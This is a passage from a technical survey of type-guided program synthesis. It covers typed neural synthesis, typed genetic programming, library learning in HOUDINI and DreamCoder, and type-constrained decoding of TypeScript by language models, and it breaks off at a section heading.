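Emilio Parisotto and colleagues developed neuro-symbolic program synthesis, a method for generating text-editing programs in which a neural network chooses what replaces each hole in an unfinished program. The network reads the program's tree from leaves to root and back, so that its description of each hole reflects the whole program. It then scores every combination of hole and replacement.

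The original method used no types. Grouwstra (2020), in *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, adapted it to a small part of Haskell and gave the network three kinds of type information:

- the types of the example inputs and outputs
- the type of each possible replacement
- the type that each hole requires

The network receives each type as text, character by character. Each operation counts as several replacements, one for each number of inputs it can take, because zip, zip □ and zip □ □ have different types.

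The network receives incomplete type information about holes. In map □ [1, 2], the hole must be filled by a function that accepts integers, so its type is Int → b. Grouwstra's system takes the type from the definition of map alone and gives the network a → b. To infer the more precise type, the system would have had to use the rest of the program.

Types also raise or lower a replacement's score only as far as the network has learned to use them, so ill-typed replacements remain possible. A type filter would remove these before scoring. Grouwstra mentions a model with such a filter, but notes that the Haskell interpreter sometimes fails on ambiguous type variables, which would limit the filter. The main results concern types given to the network as information.

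### What a grammar cannot express

Many synthesisers use a context-free grammar to restrict the programs they generate. Such a grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol at a time, regardless of what surrounds it. If a language has only a few simple types, the grammar can enforce them without a separate type system. For example, it can have one symbol for integer expressions and another for truth values, with a rule that "less than" turns two integer expressions into a truth value.

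This equivalence does not hold for polymorphic types. The function zip, which pairs the elements of two lists, has the type [a] → [b] → [(a, b)]. A grammar would need a separate rule for every choice of a and b. H+ uses abstract types to avoid the same growth.

One polymorphic type covers all these cases and specifies which parts have to match. In Grouwstra's example, a function takes a list with elements of any type and a list of integer positions, and returns the elements at those positions. Its type requires the elements of the result to have the same type as those of the first list, and the positions to be integers.

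### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Grouwstra generated 259 tasks, each with a program of at most three nodes (operations or values), and divided them into training, validation and test sets. If two programs behaved the same way on every input type that one of them accepted, Grouwstra kept only one. Otherwise the network could have learned a program in training and reproduced it in the test.

For each test task, the system sampled 20 or 100 programs and succeeded if any of them gave the right outputs. The table shows average accuracy over four training runs:

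| Model | 20 samples | 100 samples | Two-node programs, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untyped | 13% | 37% | 36% |
| Untyped, larger network | 12% | 38% | 38% |
| Typed | 22% | 48% | 55% |
| Random choice | 14% | 33% | 25% |

Types raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The larger untyped network had roughly as many parameters as the typed one, so the gain did not come from size alone. All the models used the same tasks and operations, so this system is the only one of the three with a control that isolates the effect of types.

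The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.010 against the untyped network and 0.024 against the larger one), but the test compares only four runs per model. It accounts for variation between training runs but not between sets of tasks. The untyped network had barely learned anything, since with 20 samples it did no better than random choice. On three-node programs, no model clearly beat random choice.

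Grouwstra attributes the poor results partly to the small dataset. Training may also have suffered because it penalised correct programs that differed from the one in the dataset. With far more data, an untyped network might learn which operations fit together, which would reduce the advantage of types, but the experiment cannot test this.

The network succeeded on tasks it had not seen in training, which is evidence of transfer. Each program only had to match the examples for its task, so the result is not evidence that the learned programs generalise.

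### Evolving well-typed programs

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and runs each one on the examples. It selects programs that do well, changes them, and repeats with the new population. Mutation replaces part of a program with random code, and crossover replaces part of it with part of another program. Without types, most of these changes would break a functional program.

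Typed genetic programming allows a replacement only if it has the type of the part it replaces. Consider two programs that take a list of integers xs:

- map (λx. x + 1) (filter even xs)
- reverse (map (λy. y × y) xs)

Crossover can replace `filter even xs` in the program `map (λx. x + 1) (filter even xs)` with `map (λy. y × y) xs` from another program, because both expressions are lists of integers. The result, `map (λx. x + 1) (map (λy. y × y) xs)`, squares every element and adds 1 to each square. Crossover cannot put `even` in the same place, because `even` is a function. Similarly, mutation can change `x + 1` into `x × 3` but not into a truth value.

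When programs contain lambdas, a replacement has to fit the context as well as the type, as the typing rules require. The expressions x + 1 and y × y are both integers, but y × y cannot replace x + 1 because the variable y is not in scope there.

*HOTGP* (Fernandes, de França and Francesquini, 2023) uses types to constrain the evolution of pure Haskell programs. It takes its operations from Haskell's standard library and supports higher-order functions, lambdas and polymorphic types. Purity makes it safer to move code between programs, since an expression gives the same result wherever its variables have the same values.

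On a standard set of benchmarks, HOTGP found correct programs more often than any of six competing algorithms. This result supports the design as a whole, but a comparison between complete systems cannot separate the effect of the types from the effects of the language, the library and the search method.

### Types in the compiler: Code Building Genetic Programming

A system can also leave mutation unrestricted and enforce types afterwards. *Code Building Genetic Programming* (Pantridge and Spector, 2020) introduced a method, CBGP, that evolves a flat list of instructions and compiles it into a typed program. *Functional Code Building Genetic Programming* (Pantridge, Helmuth and Spector, 2022) redesigned CBGP to use Hindley–Milner types.

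The compiler reads the list from left to right and puts each value or function on a stack. When it reaches the instruction APP, it takes the function nearest the top and looks down the stack for inputs of the right types. If it finds none, it skips the instruction. For example, it would compile the list

xs, inc, even, map, APP

by choosing map, then even as the nearest function of one input, and then xs. The result, map even xs, is well-typed but returns truth values. If the task requires a list of integers, nothing on the stack has the right type and the candidate receives a penalty. A mutation that deletes even from the list gives map inc xs, which has the required type.

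Pantridge and colleagues tested the method on 14 problems from PSB1, a benchmark suite that draws on introductory programming textbooks. They ran the system 100 times per problem, with 100 training examples, and counted a run as successful only if the program also passed 300 unseen tests. The first four columns of numbers below show the percentage of successful runs. The last column shows how many of the CBGP programs that passed the training examples also passed the unseen tests.

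| Problem | CBGP | PushGP | G3P | GE | CBGP, also passed unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest of four numbers | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100% |
| Mirror image | 100 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 100% |
| Number input and output | 100 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100% |
| Sum of two vectors | 100 | 11 | 85 | 1 | 100% |
| Negative numbers to zero | 99 | 80 | 98 | 32 | 100% |
| Median | 98 | 55 | 65 | 99 | 100% |
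| Vector average | 88 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Compare string lengths | 22 | 32 | 3 | 30 | 79% |
| Last index of zero | 10 | 62 | 24 | 13 | 92% |
| Spaces to newlines | 0 | 87 | 0 | – | – |
| Label a number small or large | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Number of odd elements | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Digits of an integer | 0 | 19 | 0 | 70 | – |
| Indices of a for loop | 0 | 2 | 25 | 0 | – |

The results for the competing methods come from earlier papers that used similar settings. PushGP evolves programs in Push, a language that keeps a separate stack for each type of data. Grammar-guided genetic programming (G3P) and grammatical evolution (GE) use grammars to generate valid programs.

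### Why the scores do not isolate types

The table does not compare typed systems with untyped ones, because Push instructions take their inputs from stacks of the right type, and Pantridge and Spector describe the code G3P produces as type-safe. CBGP differs from these systems in its support for polymorphic functions, which makes it easier to include functions such as map.

Pantridge and colleagues matched CBGP's operations to PushGP's as closely as they could, but control flow still differed. CBGP uses map, filter and reduce (a fold), while the other systems use loops and similar constructs. This could explain the result on the sum of two vectors, where CBGP needs only map, addition and the two inputs. Relying on these functions may also explain some failures, if the remaining problems need longer programs when loops are unavailable. Pantridge and colleagues do not know whether those problems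 have short solutions.

CBGP's high pass rates on unseen tests bear more directly on generalisation. In a separate study of PushGP, fewer than 75% of the programs that solved the training examples passed the unseen tests on four of these problems, including median and negative numbers to zero. Pantridge and colleagues call CBGP's rate "not easily explained", but suggest that it cannot easily build a large program that memorises the examples, because extra instructions often produce unused fragments instead of a longer program. Most solutions were close in length to the shortest that any run found, even before a final simplification step.

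Types may contribute by reducing the number of wrong programs that could fit the examples, as the sample-size bound for typed logic programs suggests. But CBGP has no pass rate for the five problems it never solved, and overfitting may be most likely on these. Pantridge and colleagues did not test the contribution of types directly. A direct test would keep CBGP's instructions, library and selection method, but let APP accept inputs of any type and count run-time errors as failures.

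In *Why Functional Program Synthesis Matters*, Garrow, Lones and Stewart (2022) evolved purely functional programs and found higher success rates on several benchmark problems, along with good generalisation. Their explanation does not depend on types. They argue that functional programs can work with fewer instructions, which leaves a smaller space to search.

### Recursion templates and comparisons with language models

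In the doctoral thesis *Functional Program Synthesis with Higher-Order Functions and Recursion Schemes*, Fernandes (2025) followed HOTGP with a system called Origami. Origami chooses a recursion scheme, a template that fixes how a program goes through its data, and evolves only the missing parts. A fold is one such template, so Origami resembles λ² in its use of recursion patterns. Fernandes et al. (2024) had already reported that the approach consistently solved problems on which many other algorithms rarely succeed.

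The latest version of Origami adds a search procedure called AC/DC and had a higher success rate than its predecessor on every problem. On 18% of the benchmark problems, it was the only method of its kind to succeed in every run. It was also the first to do so on any problem in PSB2, a harder successor to PSB1. Because both versions evolve typed programs, the improvement is evidence for the search procedure but not evidence about the value of types.

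Fernandes also compared Origami with language models and found it competitive. Among the genetic programming methods, it had the highest overall win rate against Copilot, a programming assistant that uses a language model. Such comparisons date quickly. The two approaches also start from different information, since Origami learns each program from examples, whereas a language model may have been trained on solutions to common textbook exercises.

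## Reusing typed functions across tasks: HOUDINI and DreamCoder

Most of the learners described so far start every task with the same components. A learner can also keep functions from programs it already found and build new programs with them. Types help because the search can treat a stored function like any other component and try it only where its type fits.

*HOUDINI* (Valkov et al., 2018) reuses neural networks in this way, and *DreamCoder* (Ellis et al., 2021) reuses pieces of ordinary functional code. Both papers measure transfer, the learner's success on new tasks.

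### Neural networks as typed functions

A network that recognises digits takes an image and returns numbers, so it is a function and can have a type. HOUDINI's types specify the dimensions of each array and whether its entries are real numbers or truth values, which HOUDINI represents as numbers between 0 and 1. For example, a small colour image might be a 28 × 28 × 3 array of real numbers, with three numbers for each pixel.

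HOUDINI connects networks using composition and three higher-order functions. The composition f ∘ g applies g and then f. One of the higher-order functions, conv (convolution), computes a new value for each element from that element and its neighbours.

| Program | Required types | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|
| f ∘ g | g : A → B and f : B → C | A → C |
| map f | f : A → B | [A] → [B] |
| fold f z | f : B → A → B and z : B | [A] → B |
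| conv f | f : [A] → B | [A] → [B] |

The higher-order functions also work on graphs, such as a grid of images in which each image has up to four neighbours.

For each task, HOUDINI generates programs with a type-directed search similar to λ²'s, starting with the shortest. It then trains the networks in each program by gradient descent, which improves their weights in many small steps. It keeps the program with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

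It then adds that program's networks to the library and freezes their weights, so training on later tasks cannot damage them. Untrained networks also stay in the library, so the search can select either an old network or a new one to train for each part of a program.

### From classifying digits to adding them

In one pair of tasks, HOUDINI first learns to classify an image of a handwritten digit and then to add up the digits in a list of such images. For the first task it finds the program `classify ∘ features`, which has an error rate of 1%. The network `features` turns an image into an array of numbers that describe it, and `classify` turns those numbers into one of ten digits.

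The second task has the type [Image] → Real. HOUDINI's best program is

(fold step 0) ∘ (map (encode ∘ features))

where features comes from the library, and encode and step are new networks. The types fit together as follows:

| Part | Type |
|---|---|
| features | Image → Features |
| encode | Features → Pair of numbers |
| map (encode ∘ features) | [Image] → [Pair of numbers] |
| step | Real → Pair of numbers → Real |
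| fold step 0 | [Pair of numbers] → Real |

Valkov and colleagues trained the program on lists of two to five images and tested how well it generalised to lists of six to eight. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives large mistakes extra weight, was 2.15 on sums of about 30. The purely neural methods in the comparison did much worse, even with all the training data. The fold already handles going through the list, so gradient descent only has to learn what to do with each image.

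### Candidates with and without types

HOUDINI has to train every program it proposes, so it can try only a few. Valkov and colleagues counted the candidate programs in a sequence of four tasks, with and without types. Without types, the search checked only that each function received the right number of inputs. The table gives the counts for programs of size six, meaning those with six library and higher-order functions in total.

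| Task | Without types | With types |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise digit A | 1,318,972 | 44 |
| Recognise digit B | 2,278,113 | 67 |
| Count the images of A in a list | 3,727,358 | 158 |
| Count the images of B in a list | 6,474,938 | 175 |

Types reduce the number of candidates by a factor of about 24,000 to 37,000. This is strong evidence that they make search more efficient, although the speedup would probably be smaller, since an untyped learner could discard programs with mismatched arrays as soon as they failed to run. The comparison only counts programs and does not measure the accuracy of the one that HOUDINI returns.

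### Reusing a counter and a path-finder

In another sequence of tasks, HOUDINI learns to recognise a digit, count it in a list, count a toy in a list of photographs, and recognise that toy. For the toy-counting task, its best programs reuse the counting network from the digit-counting task and put new image networks in front of it. Because the counter's weights are frozen, training has to adjust the image networks until they produce values the counter can use.

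This gives HOUDINI a toy recogniser as a by-product. One of its candidates for the last task consists entirely of image networks from the toy-counting program. Although HOUDINI had trained these networks only on counts, the candidate had an error rate of 6%, compared with 5% for newly trained networks.

Valkov and colleagues compared HOUDINI with networks trained separately for each task and with two standard transfer methods. One copies all the weights from the previous task except the output layer's, and the other adds connections between old and new networks. On counting tasks where earlier learning could help, HOUDINI had a much lower error than either transfer method. The method that copies weights cannot select which earlier task's weights to reuse.

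The hardest sequence involves shortest paths through a grid of images. Each image shows a number that determines the cost of passing through it. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves such problems by repeatedly updating the estimated cost d(u) of reaching each node u:

new d(u) = the smaller of d(u) and the lowest value of d(v) + w(v) among the neighbours v of u

where w(v) is the cost of passing through v. The update uses only a node and its neighbours, so HOUDINI can express it with conv. It learned a network that approximates this update on grids of digits, then reused the network on grids of speed-limit signs. Training used grids of up to 4 × 4 images, and testing used 5 × 5.

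HOUDINI's error was 1.50 on the digit grids and 3.31 on the sign grids. A transfer baseline that reused the digit-reading network had errors of 1.76 and 2.08, so it did better than HOUDINI on the signs. A separately trained network did far worse than both on the signs, with an error of about 7.

### Parts that fit but do not work

The type of a network guarantees the form of its output but not its accuracy on new inputs. Valkov and colleagues list the best three programs for each task, and some of these reuse more than they should:

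| New task | Error with new image networks | Error with reused digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Add up digits | 2.58 | 4.30 |
| Count toys | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Find shortest paths between signs | 3.48 | 6.91 |

The digit-reading network had not been trained on traffic signs, but its type allowed it to take them as input. The researchers had resized the signs and added colour channels to the digits, so that both were 28 × 28 × 3 arrays. If the dimensions had differed, the type check would have rejected the program solely because of the image format.

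The first row has a different explanation, since the classifier was accurate on these same images. Reusing only its features network, as in the program with an error of 2.15, worked better than reusing all or none of the classifier. Types don't indicate how much of an old program is worth keeping.

A second version of HOUDINI, which evolves programs instead of enumerating them, failed on the grids for a different reason. Its best programs had the required type, from grid to grid, but they applied a network to each image separately. The cost of a route depends on more than one image, so no choice of weights could make these programs correct.

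Separate types for digits and signs would exclude the program with an error of 6.91, but they could also exclude useful programs. In one of the longer sequences, HOUDINI combined an image network trained on toys with a new output network and recognised a digit with an error rate of 0.48%, close to the 0.24% of entirely new networks. HOUDINI chooses between such combinations by measuring how well each one works on validation examples.

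### How DreamCoder builds its library

DreamCoder's library contains ordinary code, so a reused function computes the same thing in every task. It may still be the wrong function for a task, but it does not become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, as a neural network can.

DreamCoder receives 100 to 200 related tasks and repeats three phases, named after an older "wake-sleep" method for training neural networks:

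1. **Waking.** It searches for a program that solves each task and keeps up to five per task.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for code that these programs share and adds it to the library as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains a neural network to predict which functions will solve a task. The training data are tasks it has already solved and tasks it creates by running random programs from the library.

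Ellis and colleagues show how the abstraction phase finds map. DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every element of a list and subtracting one from every element. Its programs, in simplified notation, are

- double xs = if xs is empty, []; otherwise (first xs + first xs) followed by double (rest xs)
- decrease xs = if xs is empty, []; otherwise (first xs − 1) followed by decrease (rest xs)

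They have the same structure, but the expression that differs is in the middle, so no single piece of code covers both loops. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program into equivalent forms. It can replace first xs + first xs with f (first xs), where f is λz. z + z, and replace first xs − 1 in the same way. The rest of both programs is then the definition of map. Each program has about 10¹⁴ such rewritings, which DreamCoder represents in a graph of about a million nodes instead of listing them.

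To decide whether a function is worth adding, DreamCoder compares total description lengths. In a slightly simplified form, it chooses the library L that minimises

−log P(L) − Σ log P(pₓ | L)

where pₓ is the best rewriting of the program for task x. Shorter code has a higher probability, so the first term measures the size of the library and the second the size of the programs written with it. Adding map increases the first term once but reduces the second for every program that uses it.

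### Types at each choice

DreamCoder's generator produces only well-typed programs whose variables are in scope. It starts from the goal type, as in the count of 25 programs, and each choice can fix a type variable, which restricts the next choice. If the goal is a list of integers and the generator chooses map : (a → b) → [a] → [b], then b = Int, and it must fill in a function of type a → Int and a list of type [a]. If it then chooses inc for the function, a must also be Int, so the remaining argument must have type [Int].

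At each step, the generator divides probability among the options that fit the required type. Polymorphism also makes new library functions more widely useful, since DreamCoder can extract map from programs on integer lists and then use it on other lists.

Search difficulty grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible options at each step and depth is the size of the program. A larger library reduces depth but adds options. The neural network offsets this by assigning most options a low probability, and types remove some options altogether.

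The effect on depth can be very large. On list tasks, DreamCoder first learned filter, then built on it to find the maximum of a list, then the nth largest element, and finally to sort the list. The sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library and took less than ten minutes to find. With only the original components, it needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

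### The rediscovery of fold

DreamCoder usually starts with map and fold in its library. In an earlier version of the DreamCoder paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) removed them to see whether the system could rediscover them. They gave it basic list operations from 1959 Lisp, a built-in component for recursion, and 20 tasks typical of an introductory programming course.

DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks. It first extracted fold, which reduces a list to a result, and then unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions, including map, filter, zip and length, in terms of these two. Functional programmers already knew that fold and unfold could serve as a basis for the rest, and DreamCoder arrived at the same organisation by compressing its own programs. The run took about five days on 64 processors. The success rate covers only the tasks from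 which DreamCoder built the library, so it does not measure transfer.

In a physics experiment, DreamCoder started with map, fold and arithmetic. It built functions for vector operations such as the inner product, then learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data.

### Solve rates and missing comparisons

For text editing, Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 synthesis competition. In a typical problem, the program must turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and abbreviate other names the same way.

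| System | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder before learning | 10 minutes | 3.7% |
| DreamCoder after learning | 10 minutes | 79.6% |
| DreamCoder after learning | 1 hour on 8 processors | 84.3% |
| CVC4, the best system in the competition | 1 hour on 8 processors | 82.4% |

CVC4 also had a hand-designed library for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems. This is good evidence of transfer but, as with Grouwstra's network, weaker evidence that each program generalises.

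Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder without the neural network and without library learning, and a version that stored whole solutions instead of extracting shared code. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all the new tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, where no alternative solved more than 60%.

All of these comparisons keep types, and even the simplest baseline, which enumerated programs for 24 hours per task, used a type-directed search. The experiments therefore show that the library and the network both help a typed learner, but they do not isolate the effect of typing.

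A suitable control would keep the library learning and the network but let the generator ignore types. It would have to run through the whole wake-sleep cycle, because a slower search solves fewer tasks in the wake phase and leaves less code for the abstraction phase. Faster search alone could therefore lead to a better library, and so to better transfer.

### Typed libraries for robots

DreamCoder needs tasks that share structure. Ellis and colleagues warn that it would not work on a mixture of easy list problems and hard graph problems, since functions learned from the lists would not help with the graphs. Robot movements are also difficult because two demonstrations of the same action rarely use the same sequence of commands.

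*REFACTOR-VLA* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) adapts DreamCoder's cycle to robots that follow written instructions. Its programs use five basic types (for velocities, forces, gripper states, positions and language), and a type checker removes ill-typed options at each step. To find equivalent movements, the system trains a model to predict the effects of actions, then groups fragments of demonstrations by their predicted effects.

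A new function enters the library only if the fragments it replaces have similar predicted effects, using it does not noticeably reduce the robot's expected reward, and it shortens the description of the programs by more than a set amount. Shaik and Venkataraman tested the system on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. LIBERO's data contain no rewards, so the reward condition had no effect.

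The main results measure how closely the groups from the grouping step match the task labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The system scored 0.749 on average, compared with 0.566 for the best earlier methods, but the version with this score also used task labels to train its predictive model. The score does not measure how often a robot completes a task.

The system admitted only three functions to the library, all of which describe the language of instructions. One represents the pattern "pick up X, place in basket" and accounts for 55% of the total saving in description length. The system could rewrite all 256 sampled demonstrations using two of the three functions, but the error in its predicted movements hardly changed.

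For the movements themselves, the system admitted no functions at any of the five thresholds that Shaik and Venkataraman tried, even after they aligned the timing of the demonstrations. They attribute this to a mismatch between the grouping step, which puts together movements with similar effects, and the extraction step, which needs programs with matching symbols in matching positions. Two ways of grasping a cup may therefore belong to the same group and have the same type, yet share no code that the system can extract. Shaik and Venkataraman suggest storing a typical continuous movement for each group instead.

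## Type rules inside a language model's code generation

HOUDINI and DreamCoder assemble programs from a library of typed components, but a language model writes a program as text, one token at a time from left to right, so type rules have to be applied differently. A checker can examine the text as it grows and block any token that would lead to a type error. Alternatively, the model can choose typing rules instead of writing text, and a separate procedure can extract the program from those choices.

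*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and reported fewer compilation errors and more correct programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool and found that the models usually wrote more correct programs without it. *TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach.

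### One token at a time

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are single characters or short strings such as `num`. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The decoding procedure draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token.

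This procedure does not enforce the rules of a programming language. Models learn most of the rules from their training data but still break them. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, failed type checks made up 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript, and syntax errors made up 6%.

Constrained decoding adds a check before each token joins the text. If no valid program could begin with the resulting text, the procedure sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. The constrainer, the component that performs this check, has to decide whether an unfinished text s has any continuation s′ that turns it into a valid program. For a language L, it decides whether s belongs to the set

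Lᵖ = { s | s s′ ∈ L for some s′ }.

An ordinary type checker cannot do this because it checks complete programs. It would reject most beginnings of a correct program because the rest is missing. The constrainer has to consider every possible ending, so it must determine whether an expression of the required type can still follow, a problem known as type inhabitation.

In an example from Mündler and colleagues, a model is writing a function that tests whether a string represents an integer. The program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number, but the built-in function `parseInt` expects a string.

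| Next piece of text | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Accept | Reject | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | Accept | Reject | `num` is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | Accept | Reject | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Accept | Accept | The argument becomes a string |

Without type constraints, the open model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With them, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

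### An automaton without dead ends

The constrainer for TypeScript is an automaton, which reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records which part of the program is being written, which variables are in scope, and what type the current expression must have. The automaton can be in several states at once, because the same text can begin different constructs.

Mündler and colleagues call an automaton a prefix automaton if every state it can reach can lead to an accepting state, one in which the program is complete. To check an unfinished text, the constrainer runs the automaton on it and checks whether any states remain. If any do, the text can be extended to a complete program. Otherwise it can't, because the automaton would run out of states at the same point in any longer text.

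The automaton is made of smaller ones. Placing two prefix automata in sequence, allowing a choice between them or repeating one produces another prefix automaton, as long as the second automaton in a sequence accepts at least one string. The automaton for variable names accepts only the names in scope, which excludes `number` in the example. The automaton for a function body requires every path through the function to return a value of the declared type.

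This last rule corrected a program by DeepSeek Coder 33B that searches for the largest divisor of a number. The loop was right, but the function would have ended without returning anything for some inputs, such as negative numbers. The constrainer required another statement after the loop, and the model added `return 1`.

### Can a number still become a string?

`num` has the type number, but it can still become a valid argument for `parseInt` because the model may add an operator, a function call or a member access (a dot followed by a name), each of which can change the type. The constrainer therefore has to work out which types remain possible.

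It first finds the types that the current fragment could have without such extensions. Suppose the variables `x: number` and `xy: string` are in scope. After the text `x`, both types are possible, since the model may write `y` next. After `xy`, only `string` remains.

The constrainer then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are extensions. The path from number to string has two steps:

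1. Numbers have a member `toString`, which leads to the type `() => string`, TypeScript's notation for a function that takes no input and returns a string.
2. Calling this function leads to string, the goal.

If an extension needs arguments, the ending can always supply them as literals, such as 0 or an empty string. A path in the graph therefore guarantees that a well-typed ending exists.

The search marks each type it visits to avoid cycles, but this alone does not guarantee that it stops. Numbers also have a member `valueOf` of type `() => number`. That function has its own `valueOf` of type `() => () => number`, and so on without end. Similarly, `head` leads to ever more deeply nested lists in a search through a Haskell library.

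Mündler and colleagues stop this growth by limiting which higher-order types the search explores. The search skips any function type more complex than both the current type and the goal, unless it contains a basic type the search has not yet explored. On the way from number to string, for example, it skips `() => number` but explores `() => string`.

The rule guarantees that the search ends, but it can block a valid program that can reach the required type only through a complicated function type. Mündler and colleagues accept this because such types are rare in practice. The constrainer still handles common higher-order functions. For `x.map(f)`, it looks for functions that could serve as `f`, uses their return type to determine the type of the resulting list, and continues the search with that type.

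The implementation covers only part of TypeScript. It has about 11,000 lines of Python, while the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. In a few places it is deliberately stricter than the compiler. For example, it requires a type annotation on every parameter of a named function, because generated code without annotations often fails to compile.

### The drop in compilation errors

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests. The table shows the results for writing HumanEval functions from a description. Each model attempted 159 tasks four times, for 636 programs per model.

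| Model | Compilation errors, unconstrained | Compilation errors, typed | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Type constraints removed about 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, averaged over the models. A perfect syntax check would have removed only 9% and 5%. Correctness rose much less, by an average of 3.5% relative to the unconstrained score. The stronger models had little room for improvement. Only 17 of Qwen's 636 programs failed to compile, so repairing all of them perfectly would have raised its score by less than three percentage points.

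The gains were larger for repairing programs that did not compile, where the number of correct programs rose by 37% on average. On the HumanEval repairs, Gemma 2 2B went from 11.6% to 20.9% correct.

Constraints also slowed generation, by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The slowdown was moderate because the first token drawn was nearly always valid (99.4% of the time for the smallest model). Earlier systems checked every token in the vocabulary at every step. When Mündler and colleagues tried this with their type constrainer, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

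A type constrainer guarantees a well-typed program only if the model finishes writing it, and most of the remaining errors came from unfinished programs. In one case, CodeLlama was about to use the member `sort` on a number, which has no such member. The constrainer steered it to `toString` instead, and the model kept adding string operations until it ran out of time or tokens.

### A replication with the opposite result

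Biagiola and colleagues ran the same constrainer with the same six models. They used three temperatures and repeated each HumanEval run ten times with different random seeds, which produced about 57,000 programs. For MBPP they used only the weakest and strongest models, which added another 47,000. Each program had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

Unconstrained decoding produced significantly more correct programs in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, temperature and benchmark. In the other two, the difference was not significant. The following results are for HumanEval at temperature 0.1.

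| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, typed | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, typed | Typed runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
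| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |

Qwen, the strongest model, had the largest loss, at ten percentage points. Additional programs that did not compile account for 7.2 of those points, and additional programs that compiled but failed the tests account for the other 2.8. Some of the programs that did not compile came from runs that ran out of time or tokens. In some other runs, the constrainer crashed.

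At higher temperatures, constraints helped the weaker models write code that compiles. With CodeLlama at temperature 1.0, for example, the share of programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%. The share of correct programs still did not increase.

### From `isPalindrome` to `isNaN`

Biagiola and colleagues explain the loss by comparing the set C of programs that the constrainer allows with the set T of valid programs in the target language, here TypeScript. A constrainer is sound if it never allows an invalid program (C ⊆ T), and complete if it never blocks a valid one (T ⊆ C). A constrainer that blocks everything is therefore sound, and one that allows everything is complete.

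The TypeScript constrainer is close to sound. Apart from runs that exceeded the limit, it let through an invalid program in only 0.69% of cases. However, it is incomplete, and one HumanEval task shows the consequences. The task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained solution calls `isPalindrome(i)` for each number in a loop and defines `isPalindrome` later in the file, which TypeScript allows.

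The constrainer does not support such forward references. With constraints, generation goes differently:

1. The model writes `is`, the beginning of `isPalindrome`.
2. No function called `isPalindrome` exists yet, so the constrainer blocks the next letters.
3. The built-in function `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number", also begins with `is`. The model completes the name that way.
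4. The model later writes a helper function called `isN`, but nothing calls it.

The finished program is well-typed, but `isNaN(i)` is false for every integer i, so both counts remain at zero if the rest of the loop stays the same. In other runs, the same substitution made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit.

Forward references, such as calls to functions defined later in the program, are difficult for any constrainer that works token by token. When the model writes the call, the constrainer can't check whether a suitable definition will follow. It could allow the call and backtrack if the definition never appears, but repeated backtracking would slow generation. In the worst case, it would amount to generating whole programs and discarding the bad ones.

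Such conflicts are common. Biagiola and colleagues took all the runs of Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval and collected 4,231 unconstrained programs that the TypeScript compiler had accepted. The constrainer's type check rejected 982 (23%) of them.

They also measured how likely each program was under the model that wrote it. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less likely than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks and significantly more likely on only 2%. With Gemma 2 2B, the least likely programs were those that ran over the limit. On tasks where both methods produced a correct program, the difference in likelihood disappeared. These results fit the explanation that the constrainer does harm when it blocks what the model would normally write.

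### Why the two studies disagree

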